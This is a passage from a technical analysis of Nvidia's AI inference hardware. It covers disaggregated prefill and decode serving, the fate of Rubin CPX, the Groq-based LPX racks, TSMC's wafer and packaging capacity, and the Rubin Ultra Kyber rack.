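| Time for the memory traffic | 3.6 milliseconds | 3.6 milliseconds |

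The prefill column is idealized because GPUs usually process long prompts in chunks, and reread the weights and the growing cache for each chunk. With chunks of 4,000 tokens, the figure falls to about 23,000 operations per byte, still far above 1,800.

Batching raises the number of operations per byte during decode only for the weights. Attention in this example stays at 15 operations per byte at any batch size, because each user has a separate cache.

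### Splitting the phases across machines

The two phases delay each other when they share a GPU. Reading the prompt above would occupy a Rubin GPU for a second, during which it couldn't continue anyone else's answer. The operator could process the prompt in 25 chunks and run a round of decode after each one, but each round would then have to wait about 40 milliseconds for a chunk to finish.

XPU.pub reports that AI companies have therefore been moving the phases onto different machines, an approach called disaggregated serving. One group of GPUs reads prompts and builds the caches, then sends each cache over the network to a second group, which writes the answers. The operator can choose the batch size and how to divide the model among the GPUs separately for each group.

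Nvidia said that using separate groups of GPUs to read prompts and write answers gave a "nearly 1.5x increase" in throughput per Blackwell GPU in a 2025 MLPerf round, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results*. Both groups used the same GPU model, so an operator can get much of the benefit without buying specialized chips.

The main drawback of using separate chips is having to move the cache between them. A Rubin GPU can send about 0.2 terabytes a second to other racks, so the 20-gigabyte cache takes 100 milliseconds to send, a tenth of the time the GPU spent on the prompt. The user doesn't have to wait that long, because the GPU can send each layer's part of the cache while it works on the next layer.

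Short follow-up messages are harder to split efficiently. If the user replies with 2,000 tokens, reading them takes only about 29 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the GPU needs the whole earlier cache, and fetching that from the decode machine would take 100 milliseconds. The operator would do better to read the reply on the decode machine or keep a second copy of the cache near the prefill machines. Each group of machines also needs its own copy of the model's weights.

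### Rubin CPX as Nvidia announced it

Nvidia planned to release Rubin CPX at the end of 2026. It described the chip as a single die with up to 30 petaflops of NVFP4 arithmetic and 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the kind of memory used in gaming graphics cards. Nvidia said the chip would run attention three times as fast as GB300 systems.

Faster attention matters most for very long prompts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. In the example above, attention needs fewer operations than the weights, but with a prompt of a million tokens it would need 7.5 times as many. NVIDIA said an hour of video can take up to a million tokens, and it also put video decoders and encoders on the chip.

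Nvidia also planned a rack called Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX, with CPX chips and Rubin GPUs in the same compute trays. *NVIDIA's New Rubin CPX Targets Future of Large-Scale Inference* (Wang, 2025) lists it at 8 exaflops, 100 terabytes of memory and 1.7 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The 72 Rubin GPUs would have provided 3.6 of the 8 exaflops, and 144 CPX chips, eight in each tray, would have provided the rest. More than half of the memory would have been CPU memory.

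The CPX was specialized for reading prompts and had too little memory bandwidth to write answers quickly. At the speed Nvidia then planned for HBM4, the Rubin GPUs would have had about 1.5 of the total 1.7 petabytes a second. That leaves between 1 and 2 terabytes a second for each CPX, less than a tenth of a Rubin GPU's bandwidth. At 1.6 terabytes a second, a CPX could do about 19,000 operations per byte, close to what the chunked prompt needs. But it would take 44 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes needed for each token of the answer, so it would write only 23 tokens a second.

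### What Nvidia would have saved

GDDR7 memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. They need neither stacked dies nor a shared wiring layer in the package, so Nvidia could have built CPX without TSMC's CoWoS packaging, as XPU.pub points out. Nvidia also left NVLink out of CPX.

SemiAnalysis estimated that CPX would cost about a quarter as much to make as a Rubin GPU, according to The Decoder. CPX was rated at 30 petaflops, 60% of the Rubin GPU's 50. If both ratings are sparse, as the reference page *Rubin CPX* assumes, CPX would have given Nvidia 2.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar of manufacturing cost as the Rubin GPU. Nvidia could also have used the HBM it saved in more decode GPUs. Customers would have saved less than Nvidia unless it had priced the chip in line with its cost.

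Patel, Nishball and Chen argued in *Another Giant Leap* (2025) that disaggregated serving needs different hardware for each phase to reach its full potential. They called CPX a "game changer", second in importance only to the first NVL72 rack.

Nvidia representative Narasimha said every $100 million invested in the infrastructure would generate $5 billion in revenue, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Rubin CPX GPU for massive-context inference for 2026*. The claim can't be checked directly because it doesn't include a token price, a time period or a level of use.

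Customers would have to pay roughly $39 per million tokens written for $100 million of Vera Rubin racks to bring in $5 billion. At Bernstein's later estimate of $9.1 million a rack, $100 million buys 11. At the rate Nvidia measured on Kimi K3, each rack would write about 93,000 tokens a second, so 11 running nonstop for four years would write about 130 trillion. Cheaper racks, charges for prompt tokens and the extra speed of CPX would lower the price needed, while idle time would raise it. The $5 billion is revenue, so it also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff.

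### Why Nvidia turned to Groq

Groq was a startup that designed inference chips called language processing units (LPUs). On Christmas Eve 2025 it signed a $20 billion licensing and talent deal with Nvidia, according to 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) reports that Nvidia got the right to use Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU less than three months later, so most of the design work must have been done before the deal.

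An LPU keeps its data in SRAM, memory built into the same die as the arithmetic circuits. An SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store a bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit. But the chip can read SRAM very quickly, because the data travels only a short distance and many small blocks of memory can be read at once.

| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU | LPX rack of 256 LPUs |
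|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 gigabytes of HBM4 | 500 megabytes of SRAM | 128 gigabytes of SRAM |
| Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 19.2 | 150 | About 38,400 |
| Time to read all of it | 15 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds | 3.3 microseconds |

By NVIDIA's figures for the LPU, each chip has almost eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but it would take 576 LPUs to hold as much data as one GPU. The 4-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill 1,000 LPUs, or about four racks. One user's 20-gigabyte cache, from the earlier example, would fill 40 LPUs.

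Nvidia divides decode itself between the two kinds of chip. Rubin GPUs read the prompt and keep the cache in HBM. According to Nvidia's launch text, as copied on SemiWiki, the GPUs then run attention for each new token, while the LPUs run the feed-forward layers, including the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. These layers hold most of a large model's weights, which are the same for every user, so the LPUs don't need to store conversations.

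The chips have to pass the token back and forth in every layer. They send only a short list of numbers each time, perhaps 16 kilobytes, but it has to be quick. In a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens a second, one at a time, each layer has about 17 microseconds for attention, the trip to the LPUs, the expert's arithmetic and the trip back. This is one reason Groq's design emphasizes deterministic execution, in which the compiler plans in advance when each operation will happen so that chips don't lose time to unpredictable waits for data.

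On August 24, 2026, NVIDIA announced that LPX was in full production. The company reported a speed of 3,400 tokens a second on the open model Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token context. CBINEWS attributes the measurement to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and reports that LPX was four times as fast as a competing platform. The cloud company Nebius was the first customer to commit to LPX.

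That is very fast, but Gemma easily fits in one LPX rack. At 4 bits per weight, a full rack could in theory read the whole model in 0.4 microseconds, but each token took 294 microseconds on average. Reading weights is therefore not the bottleneck, and attention and communication probably take most of the time. The result doesn't show how fast LPX would be with a model of a trillion parameters or more, which would need several racks and more communication.

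Nvidia's revenue claim for LPX depends on those larger models. The company says adding LPX to Vera Rubin can bring in ten times as much revenue per watt. In its footnotes, the company assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters, 400,000 tokens already in the cache, and prices of $45 and $150 per million tokens for the two fastest tiers of service. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would fill about eight LPX racks. Operators would need enough customers willing to pay those prices, and some of those customers might be switching from a slower service the same operator already sells.

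### What became of Rubin CPX

Nvidia dropped the original Rubin CPX in March 2026. The chip was missing from Huang's keynote and slides that month (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026). "We've pulled CPX. It's still a good idea," Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said at a GTC press session, according to the Tom's Hardware transcript. He said Nvidia wanted to focus on speeding up decode with the LPU in 2026 and would consider CPX further for the next generation. In *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, Wccftech interpreted this to mean a similar chip could arrive with Feynman.

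It is less clear whether Nvidia then revived the project. By early September, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian electronics suppliers, was reporting that Nvidia had restarted CPX with a very different design and would begin production in the first quarter of 2027 (李, *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*). The chip he describes has 168 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of GDDR7, nearly as much computing power as a Rubin GPU, and the same maximum power of 2,300 watts. It has its own racks, which customers could buy in units of 64 chips, and sends finished caches to the Rubin GPUs over Ethernet.

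On November 17, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed at SC26, a supercomputing conference, that it had canceled CPX. This report is newer than Kuo's and attributes the news to Nvidia, but HardverFokusz.hu is a small site and doesn't quote the company. The report also refers to the "previously announced" CPX, so the cancellation might apply only to the GDDR7 version. Customers can't count on a prefill chip from Nvidia in 2027 unless the company announces one.

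If Kuo's details are right, the redesign gives up much of the original saving. The chip would still have 42% less HBM than a Rubin GPU and less NVLink bandwidth, but it would compete with Rubin for scarce memory and probably for packaging. The changes also suggest a weakness in the first design. A trillion-parameter model would have filled almost all the memory of four CPX chips, and without NVLink the chips would have had to exchange partial results over much slower connections. Kuo's version connects the eight chips in each tray over NVLink at 1 to 1.5 terabytes a second.

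Analysts have given other reasons for the withdrawal. StorageReview argues, more convincingly than Wccftech, that CPX didn't seem to do much that a Rubin GPU couldn't, apart from faster attention. Wccftech suggests that customers now care less about long prompts and more about the time to the first token. This explanation is weak because that wait is mostly prefill when the prompt is long, and a prefill chip should shorten it. CPX would have made prefill cheaper, whereas LPX lets Nvidia's customers sell answers at speeds that GPUs alone can't reach with large models. With a limited number of engineers, Nvidia had good reason to put LPX first. According to 3DTested, Samsung makes the LPU, so it doesn't use TSMC's wafers. It also needs no HBM.

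### Specialized chips or one general GPU

A specialized chip saves money only while the operator has enough of the right work for it. Suppose a Rubin GPU costs $40,000, and a prefill chip costs $10,000 and reads prompts 60% as fast. An operator has enough work for 100 GPUs, half of it prefill, and could choose between two fleets:

- 100 Rubin GPUs, for $4 million
- 50 Rubin GPUs and 83 prefill chips, for $2.83 million

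The mixed fleet costs 29% less for the same work. But if prefill later falls to a quarter of the work, the operator needs 75 GPUs for decode and has only 50. The mixed fleet can then handle two-thirds of the load, while many of its prefill chips are idle, and it costs 6% more per unit of work than the general fleet.

If prefill instead grows to three-quarters of the work, the mixed fleet can still handle all of it, because 25 of its GPUs can switch from writing answers to reading prompts. An operator who is unsure about future demand should therefore buy fewer prefill chips than the current workload justifies.

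The balance between prefill and decode can change quickly. Kuo estimates that prefill makes up more than half of all inference work. Longer prompts would raise that share, but operators can lower it by storing and reusing caches, which Nvidia encourages with its own storage racks. Models that reason at length before answering also do more decode for each prompt. Chip designers have to predict this balance years ahead, and Nvidia changed its mind about CPX within six months.

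LPX carries a similar risk. LPUs have too little memory to practically replace GPUs for other work, so an operator who can't find enough customers for very fast answers will have expensive racks that are mostly idle. The Rubin GPUs beside them could still train models, read prompts or serve slower answers.

Nvidia is nevertheless planning more specialized chips. At SC26 it announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific simulation that it expects to release in 2028 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*). It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, compared with 28,672 in today's Rubin (TechSpot, 2026, *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*). As Nvidia devotes more of its main GPU to 4-bit arithmetic for AI, customers with other work have more reason to want a separate chip.

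## Can TSMC make enough chips and packages?

TSMC makes the dies for every Rubin GPU and packages them with their memory, but its customers want more dies and packaging than it can deliver. When an analyst suggested in July 2026 that demand for TSMC's most advanced processes was 30% to 50% above supply, chief executive C.C. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October, the company said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

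### From wafer to finished GPU

A Rubin die starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer over several months, using its 3-nanometer process. "3-nanometer" refers to a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any part.

Nvidia hasn't published the die's area. If it is 800 square millimeters, close to the reticle limit, about 64 whole dies fit on a wafer. With an average of one randomly placed defect per 10 square centimeters, only 45% of the dies would have no defects. Nvidia can still sell many of the others by switching off the damaged multiprocessors. If 60% to 80% of dies are usable, each wafer provides enough for 19 to 25 GPUs, at two dies each.

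Manufacturers test the dies before packaging them, because each package needs two good ones. If 70% of dies worked and a factory paired them without testing, only 49% of the pairs would work.

CoWoS then joins the two dies to eight stacks of HBM4. In the original version, everything sits on one large sheet of silicon wiring. TSMC prints that sheet with the same machines as the dies, so it must stitch several exposures together to exceed the reticle limit. A large sheet also breaks easily. With Blackwell, Nvidia adopted a newer version, CoWoS-L, which replaces most of the silicon with a resin layer containing copper wires. It uses small silicon bridges only where neighboring parts need thousands of very fine connections.

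Each package also needs a substrate, a small, many-layered circuit board that spreads the package's tiny contacts far enough apart to connect to a server board. The substrate's core contains glass cloth, woven from fine glass fibers, which keeps it stiff and limits how much it expands when hot. The finished GPU then goes through another round of tests. Wei said in July that test machines were in short supply too, because some customers' products now need more testing.

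TSMC's packaging yields are above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). The remaining failures are expensive because the memory is usually lost with the package. At Bernstein's price for HBM4, a 2% failure rate would waste about $300 million of memory per million GPUs.

### Why larger packages are harder to make

Silicon shrinks less than the substrate beneath it as a package cools after soldering. Over a 200°C drop, a 57-millimeter strip of silicon shrinks by about 0.03 millimeters, while a typical substrate of the same length shrinks by about 0.17 millimeters. The mismatch bends the package and strains the joints near its edges. At the same curvature, a package twice as wide rises four times as far from flat. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei named heat removal and this warping as challenges.

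As with taller memory stacks, a package with more parts is more likely to have a bad bond. If 99.8% of parts bonded correctly, 98% of packages with Rubin's ten dies and stacks would have no bad bonds, compared with 96% of packages with 20 parts.

Larger packages also fit less neatly on a round wafer. Engineers measure package area in reticles. TSMC said in October that it was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions. The table below assumes square packages and a reticle of 800 square millimeters.

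| Package area (reticles) | Side (millimeters) | Packages per wafer | Share of the wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 13 | 59% |
| 5 | 63 | 12 | 68% |
| 9 | 85 | 5 | 51% |

A nine-reticle package has 2.25 times the area of a four-reticle one but uses 2.6 times as much packaging capacity. TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS for assembling packages on rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. In July, Wei said CoPoS needed about another year to mature.

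### How many Rubin GPUs could TSMC package?

Rubin's two dies take up about two reticles of area, and the memory stacks and the gaps between parts probably take up almost as much again. About 13 square packages of that size would fit on a wafer. Fewer would fit if the packages were oblong or larger, so 10 to 13 is a reasonable range.

Outside estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity are fairly close together. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. TechNews reported in July that the investment bank Mizuho had raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

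These figures are end-of-period or peak values, so each year's average is lower. Suppose TSMC averaged 100,000 wafers a month in 2026 and averages 165,000 in 2027. TSMC doesn't publish Nvidia's share, but 50% to 60% is a plausible assumption for 2026. Morgan Stanley expects that share to fall in 2027 as AMD uses more CoWoS (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

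| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | 100,000 | 165,000 |
| Nvidia's assumed share | 50–60% | 45–55% |
| Nvidia's wafers for the year | 600,000–720,000 | 890,000–1.09 million |
| GPUs, if every wafer went to Rubin (millions) | 5.9–9.2 | 8.7–13.9 |

Nvidia could therefore package many more GPUs in 2027 even with a smaller share. The totals are upper limits, because Nvidia also needs CoWoS for Blackwell, which accounted for most of its data-center sales in 2026.

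### Why Nomura cut its forecast

In November 2026, the investment bank Nomura lowered its forecast for Rubin and Rubin Ultra in 2026 from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. The bank blamed weak HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling denser systems.

If a unit is one package, 1.63 million units would need 130,000 to 170,000 CoWoS wafers, only 18% to 28% of Nvidia's assumed supply for the year. Total packaging capacity therefore doesn't explain why the forecast is so low. The forecast depends more on how Nvidia divided its wafers between Blackwell and Rubin, and on how soon it had enough memory to pair with Rubin's dies.

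The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the number of racks Nvidia has shipped. That many GPUs would fill about 22,600 NVL72 racks, which would take Nvidia almost two years to deliver at 1,000 a month. Nomura may be counting chips when TSMC finishes them, months before they reach a customer in a rack. This seems likely because the forecast includes Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia doesn't plan to sell until 2027. Nomura could also be counting dies, in which case the forecast would be for 815,000 GPUs. Either way, the forecast doesn't mean that customers will have 1.63 million Rubin GPUs running by the end of 2026.

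Nomura changed its rack forecast less. It cut its 2026 estimate for NVL72 racks from 62,000 to 60,000 and raised its 2027 estimate from 66,000 to 75,000, partly because SpaceX plans to expand its computing capacity. The 2026 figure must include Blackwell racks, since 60,000 racks hold 4.3 million GPUs. Nomura's two-year total rose by 7,000 racks, so it expects a delay rather than weaker demand.

If all 75,000 racks in 2027 held Rubin GPUs, they would need 5.4 million GPUs. That is well below the 8.7 million at the low end of the CoWoS estimate, though Nvidia also has to package GPUs for smaller systems.

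### Which part is scarcest?

HBM4 is probably the tightest limit on Rubin at the end of 2026. Nomura's explanation points to it, and Nvidia has already accepted slower memory and asked suppliers for shorter stacks. Nvidia has also reserved future supply, with memory commitments of $160 billion by August, according to *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* in Tom's Hardware.

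Packaging is tight as well. Wei said in July that a lack of packaging capacity "limits my customers' growth". He was talking about TSMC's customers in general, though, and the shortage may be worse for those with smaller allocations than Nvidia's. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which also suggests that capacity is scarce.

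But TSMC can expand packaging faster than it can build chip factories. According to Chen's July report, the wait for CoWoS equipment is seven to nine months or more. Packaging is also relatively cheap. Packaging, testing and mask making together account for only 10% to 20% of the $60 billion to $64 billion TSMC plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. Customers can also use other packaging companies. NVIDIA is adding capacity with Amkor and SPIL, and Wei said he welcomed competing packaging methods because they would help TSMC sell more wafers.

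Wafers are likely to become a tighter limit than packaging in 2027. Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. On the July call, an analyst recalled that TSMC's 2026 technology symposium had shown capacity for its 3- and 5-nanometer processes growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the plans were now bigger. Even so, CoWoS packaging capacity would grow by 54% if it rose from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000.

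TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometer chips:

| New 3-nanometer factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment, which can help sooner than the new factories. Most of the new factories' output will come too late for GPUs Nvidia sells in 2027, because production starts slowly and chips from finished wafers still have to be packaged and assembled into racks.

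Nvidia competes for these wafers with Apple, Google, AMD and others. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon's chip unit was getting more 3-nanometer wafers. AI agents have also increased demand for CPUs. Some makers of high-bandwidth memory use the 3-nanometer process for their base dies, so part of the memory supply depends on the same factories.

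Nvidia's GPUs seem to need a fairly small share of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. At 22 GPUs per wafer, the 5.4 million GPUs for 2027 would take about 20,000 wafers a month. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the 3-nanometer process brought in 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafer revenue was $40 billion and each 3-nanometer wafer sold for $22,000, TSMC was selling about 200,000 of them a month. Nvidia's GPUs would take a tenth of those, and its CPUs and other chips would add to that share. Nvidia could therefore increase its output substantially if TSMC gave it priority, but Wei said in April that the company doesn't "play favorites among our customers".

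Customers may also be exaggerating how much they need. Wei said he believed each of them, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. In October, it said demand still exceeded supply by its own estimate, which accounts for power supplies and customers' finances.

There is less public evidence about substrates and glass cloth. Nvidia's new substrate agreements suggest that it expects a shortage as production grows, but not that substrates are limiting Rubin now.

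### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's commitments reached $390 billion in November 2026, according to Shilov. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, calls these supply commitments. Shilov's total of $540 billion includes commitments to customers, so only the $390 billion figure indicates what Nvidia plans to buy.

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October, so it spent about $29 billion making its products. At that rate, $390 billion would last more than three years. If costs grew by 75% a year, the rate at which Nvidia expects revenue to grow in fiscal 2028, it would last a little under two years.

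The commitments don't translate directly into a number of GPUs. If HBM4 prices triple, as Bernstein forecast, Nvidia has to commit three times as much money for the same amount of memory. Suppliers also can't deliver from a factory that doesn't exist yet, although a contract can give them a reason to build one.

The substrate maker Kinsus, for example, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times at its site in Taoyuan, Taiwan, under an agreement announced on November 17. Nvidia expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the additional capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2028. The expansion will do little for Rubin in its first year, but it could be important for Rubin Ultra and Feynman. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has also agreed to add substrate capacity and improve production at its existing factories.

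### A16, the process reported for Feynman

Press reports say Nvidia will make Feynman on A16, a more advanced TSMC process, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. A16 stands for 16 angstroms, or 1.6 nanometers, though TSMC counts it as part of its 2-nanometer family.

A16's main new feature is backside power delivery, which TSMC calls Super Power Rail. In today's chips, the transistors sit beneath many layers of metal wires that carry both signals and power. The power has to pass through all these layers, and the thinnest wires waste some of it. To make an A16 chip, TSMC builds the transistors and signal wires, turns the wafer over, thins it and adds the power wires to the back. The current then takes a shorter path through thicker wires, and the front has more room for signal wires.

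GPUs benefit because they use large currents at low voltages. One that draws 1,800 watts at 0.7 volts needs about 2,600 amps. If the wiring had a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm, it would turn 66 watts into heat and lower the voltage by almost 4%. Halving the resistance would halve both the heat and the voltage drop. However, thinning the silicon makes it harder for heat to spread, and the extra steps raise the cost.

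TSMC says A16 is 8% to 10% faster than its improved 2-nanometer process at the same power, or uses 15% to 20% less power at the same speed. Those gains are much smaller than the ones Nvidia usually claims for a new generation, so most of Feynman's improvement would have to come from its design, packaging and memory.

In October 2025, TSMC said A16 was on track for volume production in the second half of 2026 (The Motley Fool, *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). If Nvidia uses A16 for Feynman, the 2028 release date leaves some room for delay. Capacity could be a bigger problem, because phone makers and other AI chip designers also want the 2-nanometer family. TSMC expects to more than double that family's annual capacity in 2027.

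### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including packaging plants. Wei gave no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, companies will have to send some of Arizona's wafers to Taiwan for assembly.

Taiwan will remain TSMC's main base for years. The company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging factories there over the next several years and five or six abroad. It also starts each new process in Taiwan so that the factories can work closely with its researchers. Feynman's first wafers would therefore probably come from there too.

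An earthquake, a blockade or a power shortage in Taiwan could therefore stop most of Nvidia's production, even after the second Arizona factory opens. Taiwan also relies on imported gas. When conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies in April 2026, TSMC told investors only that the government had secured enough gas through at least May.

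## What is Rubin Ultra, and when will its Kyber rack arrive?

Nvidia plans to sell Rubin Ultra, a larger version of its Rubin GPU, in 2027. It designed the Kyber rack to hold 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, twice as many GPUs as an Oberon rack holds. Analysts have reported that Rubin Ultra will have half as many dies as planned and that the Kyber rack will arrive a year late.

### The 2025 plan

In March 2025, Nvidia planned to put four dies in each Rubin Ultra package instead of two. Data Center Dynamics reported that each package would be rated at 100 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and have a terabyte of HBM4E. The Kyber rack, then called NVL576, was due in the second half of 2027. Huang said it would consume 600 kilowatts and have 2.5 million parts.

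Nvidia rated the rack at 15 exaflops for 4-bit inference and claimed a 14-fold improvement over the GB300 NVL72. Much of that improvement came from the number of GPU dies, which would have been four times as high. Nvidia also probably compared a sparse rating for Rubin Ultra with a dense one for the GB300. Rubin Ultra's 100 petaflops is exactly twice Rubin's 50, which Nvidia now describes as a sparse rating, and the 14-fold claim works out only against the GB300's dense rating. If both ratings were dense, the improvement would be about ninefold.

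### How Kyber differs from Oberon

The trays of an Oberon rack lie flat and slide in like drawers. Behind them, four cartridges hold about 5,000 copper cables, more than two miles in total, that carry NVLink between the GPUs and the switches.

Kyber's compute trays, which Nvidia calls blades, stand vertically. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, described the version the company showed in March 2026. It has two chassis of 18 blades, and each blade has four GPUs and two Vera CPUs. The 2025 prototype had 72 smaller blades with two GPUs and two CPUs each, so Nvidia has halved the number of CPUs per GPU.

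Another 12 blades behind the GPUs hold 72 NVLink 7 switches. Every GPU has one link to every switch, so data can still pass between any two GPUs through a single switch. That takes 10,368 links (144 × 72), each a pair of wires. An Oberon rack has half as many GPUs and needs half as many links, which matches Nvidia's figure of about 5,000 cables.

Doubling the number of cables in a rack would make it very hard to assemble, so Nvidia replaces them with a midplane, a large circuit board between the compute blades and the switch blades. Both types of blade plug directly into the board, and thin copper lines inside it, called traces, carry the signals. Patel and colleagues describe two midplanes per rack, one for each chassis.

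NVLink 7 connects more GPUs than NVLink 6 but is no faster for each one. It keeps the 3.6 terabytes a second that Nvidia then gave for Rubin, according to Shilov, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*. The whole rack would have about 0.52 petabytes a second, roughly a third of the 1.5 that Nvidia listed in 2025. Patel and colleagues found this hard to believe and suspected that the new switch would be twice as fast as the old one, although all their evidence from suppliers suggested otherwise.

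Customers can still benefit from joining more GPUs at the same speed. Suppose a model's 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Split over 72 GPUs, that is 69 gigabytes per GPU, which a GPU with Rubin's memory bandwidth needs 3.6 milliseconds to read. Split over 144, each GPU's share falls to 35 gigabytes and the read time to 1.8 milliseconds. In decode, the GPUs may have to read nearly all of these weights in every round, so the larger group can answer faster. It also has more memory left for users' caches.

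### Why the midplane is hard to make

Trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware describe a 78-layer board with an area of nearly one square meter. Manufacturers would make it by pressing together three 26-layer sections. The gaps between traces are 25 micrometers or less, about a third of the width of a human hair.

A signal gets weaker as it travels along a trace, because the copper turns some of its energy into heat and the insulation around it absorbs more. Both losses grow with frequency. If a trace lost 1 decibel per inch, a tenth of the signal's power would remain after 10 inches and a hundredth after 20. Good cables lose much less over the same distance. Even Kyber uses short cables between the switch chips and the midplane because, according to Patel and colleagues, the distance is too long for traces.

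Reflections are another problem. A trace's impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a signal moving along it, and part of the signal bounces back wherever that ratio changes. Kyber's links are especially sensitive to this because each pair of wires carries data in both directions at once. A signal that loses 99% of its power along the way arrives with a tenth of its original voltage. If the receiving chip's own outgoing signal passes from a stretch of trace 5% above the target impedance to one 5% below it, 5% of its voltage bounces back, creating an echo with half the voltage of the incoming signal. The chip can subtract most of this echo because it comes from the chip's own signal, but the board still has to keep impedance within about 5% of the target.

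More layers mean more chances for faults. If each layer had a 99.5% chance of being good, 88% of the 26-layer sections would work, but only 68% of complete boards made from three untested sections would. Testing lets a manufacturer discard a bad section early, but a mistake in the final pressing still wastes all three. The layers also have to line up, and they stretch and shrink slightly under heat and pressure. A change of just 0.01% over half a meter moves a trace by 50 micrometers, twice the gap between neighboring traces. Signals move between layers through plated holes, which a misaligned drill can easily put in the wrong place.

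The finished board must also be flat, because the connectors of 18 compute blades have to meet it at the same depth. A half-meter board that bows by 0.5% of its length is 2.5 millimeters out of line in the middle. That would be acceptable for many ordinary circuit boards, but high-speed connectors typically tolerate only a millimeter or two. A stiff frame can pull the board flat, but this strains its layers and solder joints.

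A technician can replace one faulty cable cartridge in an Oberon rack and keep the other three, but one bad trace in a Kyber rack can mean replacing a midplane that serves 72 GPUs.

### From four dies to two

Huang showed a Rubin Ultra tray at GTC in March 2026, and Nvidia still described the GPU as having four dies and a terabyte of HBM4E. The tray didn't prove that the four-die package worked. heise online's *Kyber Rack* noted that covers hid the GPU positions and that Nvidia presumably had no finished samples.

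Doubts about the package appeared about two weeks later, on April 1, when TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that chip production plans were still based on two dies. SemiAnalysis reported at the end of June that Nvidia had canceled the four-die version. Shilov, writing about that report, explained that Nvidia would have had to connect four nearly reticle-sized dies and cool them along with 16 memory stacks. The new package would have eight. Schilling also blamed packaging in the headline of *Probleme beim Packaging*.

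Nvidia did not confirm the change in these accounts, and Shilov warned that the information was unofficial. But the 192- and 256-gigabyte samples that The Information described in August also suggest two dies. If they had 16 stacks, each stack would hold 12 or 16 gigabytes, less than half the capacity of a stack in today's Rubin.

Halving the number of dies in each package halves its computing throughput, unless Nvidia makes the dies faster. The table assumes that each die keeps Rubin's rating of 25 petaflops for sparse 4-bit inference.

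| GPU and rack | GPU packages | GPU dies | Exaflops per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin in Oberon, on sale now | 72 | 144 | 3.6 |
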